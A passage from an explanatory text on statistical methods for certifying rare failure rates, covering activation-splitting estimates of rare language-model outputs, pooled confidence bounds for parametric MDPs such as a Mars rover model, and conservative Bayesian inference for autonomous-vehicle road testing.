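2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated.
3. Split each activation into the part that points towards the target token and the remainder.
4. Combine each first part with each remainder, which gives n² artificial activations, and compute how often the target token would rank highest.

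A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can return a positive probability even if no actual input has produced the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which tests such methods on probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, notes that the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated parts are also independent if the activations are jointly normal, but otherwise the estimate can be biased.

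The bias can be large. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is unusually large for one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the token appears once in a million inputs. If the same inputs make both parts large, it appears once in 1,000. The correlation can still be zero, because the parts may be large in either direction and the signs may cancel.

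### Pooling transitions that share a cause

For 100 state-action pairs with the same failure probability, adding up the counts reduced the bound for each pair from 0.0076 to 0.00003. Failure probabilities are rarely exactly equal, though. More often, they differ but depend on the same few unknown quantities.

Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method for this case. One of their examples is a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability

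v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels, and v₁ and v₂ are known numbers that depend on the position. An MDP whose probabilities are formulas of this type is a parametric MDP. The method has four steps:

1. Add up the counts of all transitions with the same formula, and compute a confidence interval for each formula.
2. Keep only those values of the parameters that satisfy all the intervals at once.
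3. For each formula, find its smallest and largest value over the parameters that remain.
4. Give these narrower intervals to the verifier as an ordinary interval MDP.

If the intervals in the first step all hold, the second step does not rule out the true parameters, so the later steps use no more of δ. The third and fourth steps lose some precision because they let each transition have its own worst-case parameters. This is deliberate, because finding the worst case for a single shared set of parameters is NP-hard in general.

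Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of a rover model with 191,868 states and set the confidence at 99.9%. The verified probability that the rover meets its specification lay between 0 and 0.797 when they only added up the counts for identical formulas, and between 0.488 and 0.515 with the new method. The new method took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for the simpler one.

The method can also bound the probability of transitions that nobody has tried. Suppose engineers have never tried *override* but know that it is exactly twice as likely as *continue* to cause a failure. If they sample *continue* 1,000 times without a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of *override* causing a failure is below 0.006.

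Pooled samples can come from many places at once, but the total number needed stays the same. A bound of 10^−9 still takes three billion samples, which could come from 3,000 identical machines with a million samples each.

The transitions may not share a parameter, in which case the bound can be too low. Suppose 99 of the 100 pairs never fail and the last one fails with probability 0.001. There is a 37% chance that all 100,000 samples are free of failures. In that case, the analyst states a bound of 0.00003 for every pair, which is 33 times too low for the last one.

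Schnitzer and colleagues offer a partial check of the assumed formulas. If the formulas are wrong, the intervals may be inconsistent with each other, leaving no parameter values after the second step. If the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty set is evidence against them. However, the check doesn't help with rare failures. If no pair has ever failed, every interval for a failure probability starts at 0, so a shared failure probability of 0 satisfies all of them, whether or not the pairs have anything in common.

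The earlier pooled bound of 0.003 on the risk of a run that visits each pair once holds even if the pairs don't share a parameter. In the example, the true risk is 0.001. The analyst needs to assume a shared parameter only for claims about one particular pair, or about runs that visit some pairs more often than others.

### Starting from prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a product before they test it, from reviewing its design and from experience with earlier products. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, and nobody can justify every detail of one.

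Conservative Bayesian inference requires the analyst to state only a partial prior belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" 10^−3. Many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

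For a test without failures, it is easy to find that prior. Let c be the analyst's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be the larger rate that the test should rule out. The most pessimistic prior puts probability c exactly at ε, because of all the rates up to ε, this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining probability just above b, where an unsafe system has the best chance of passing. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore at least

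c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n].

Take the driving case, with b equal to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. The table shows how many miles without a death are enough to reach 95%, and how often a car with a death rate just above the human one would pass the test:

| Confidence before the test, c | Miles without a death | Chance that a car slightly worse than a human driver passes |
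|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million | 4% |
| 80% | 159 million | 18% |
| 90% | 76 million | 44% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

An analyst who is 90% sure beforehand needs about a quarter of the 275 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the mileage to a feasible level. An analyst who is 50% sure needs more miles than a test that uses no prior at all. If the prior belief concerns the target rate itself, so that ε equals b, testing does not increase confidence, because the most pessimistic prior then gives safe and unsafe cars rates so close together that the data cannot distinguish them.

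Earlier versions of the method assumed a test without failures, which suits a nuclear protection system but not a car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to tests in which failures occur, but the analyst must also name a lowest credible failure rate, which has a role similar to that of p_min. Without this lower limit, the most pessimistic prior that fits the analyst's statement after one failure would put probability c on a failure rate of 0. The failure rules out that rate, so the confidence would drop to 0.

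The last column of the table shows the effect of a wrong prior. The 95% is now a degree of belief, and it no longer limits how often the test passes an unsafe system. The result therefore depends on how c is justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered the most common argument for a high c, that a company's earlier products were all safe. By Laplace's rule of succession, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give the 90% in the table, and 18 give 95%, so the new product would need no testing.

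But an earlier product counts as a success only if it really met the limit, and confirming that for even one product takes the hundreds of millions of miles of observation that the method was supposed to avoid. The new product must also resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are. A mathematical proof that the software is correct can also raise c, but only if the formal model behind the proof is accurate.

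Defenders of the method can answer that engineers rely on such beliefs anyway, and that the method makes them state the belief as a number others can challenge. It also removes one source of error, because the result no longer depends on the shape of a prior that someone chose for convenience. If a regulator accepts only 80% where the manufacturer claims 90%, the table shows that the manufacturer needs another 83 million miles of driving without a death.
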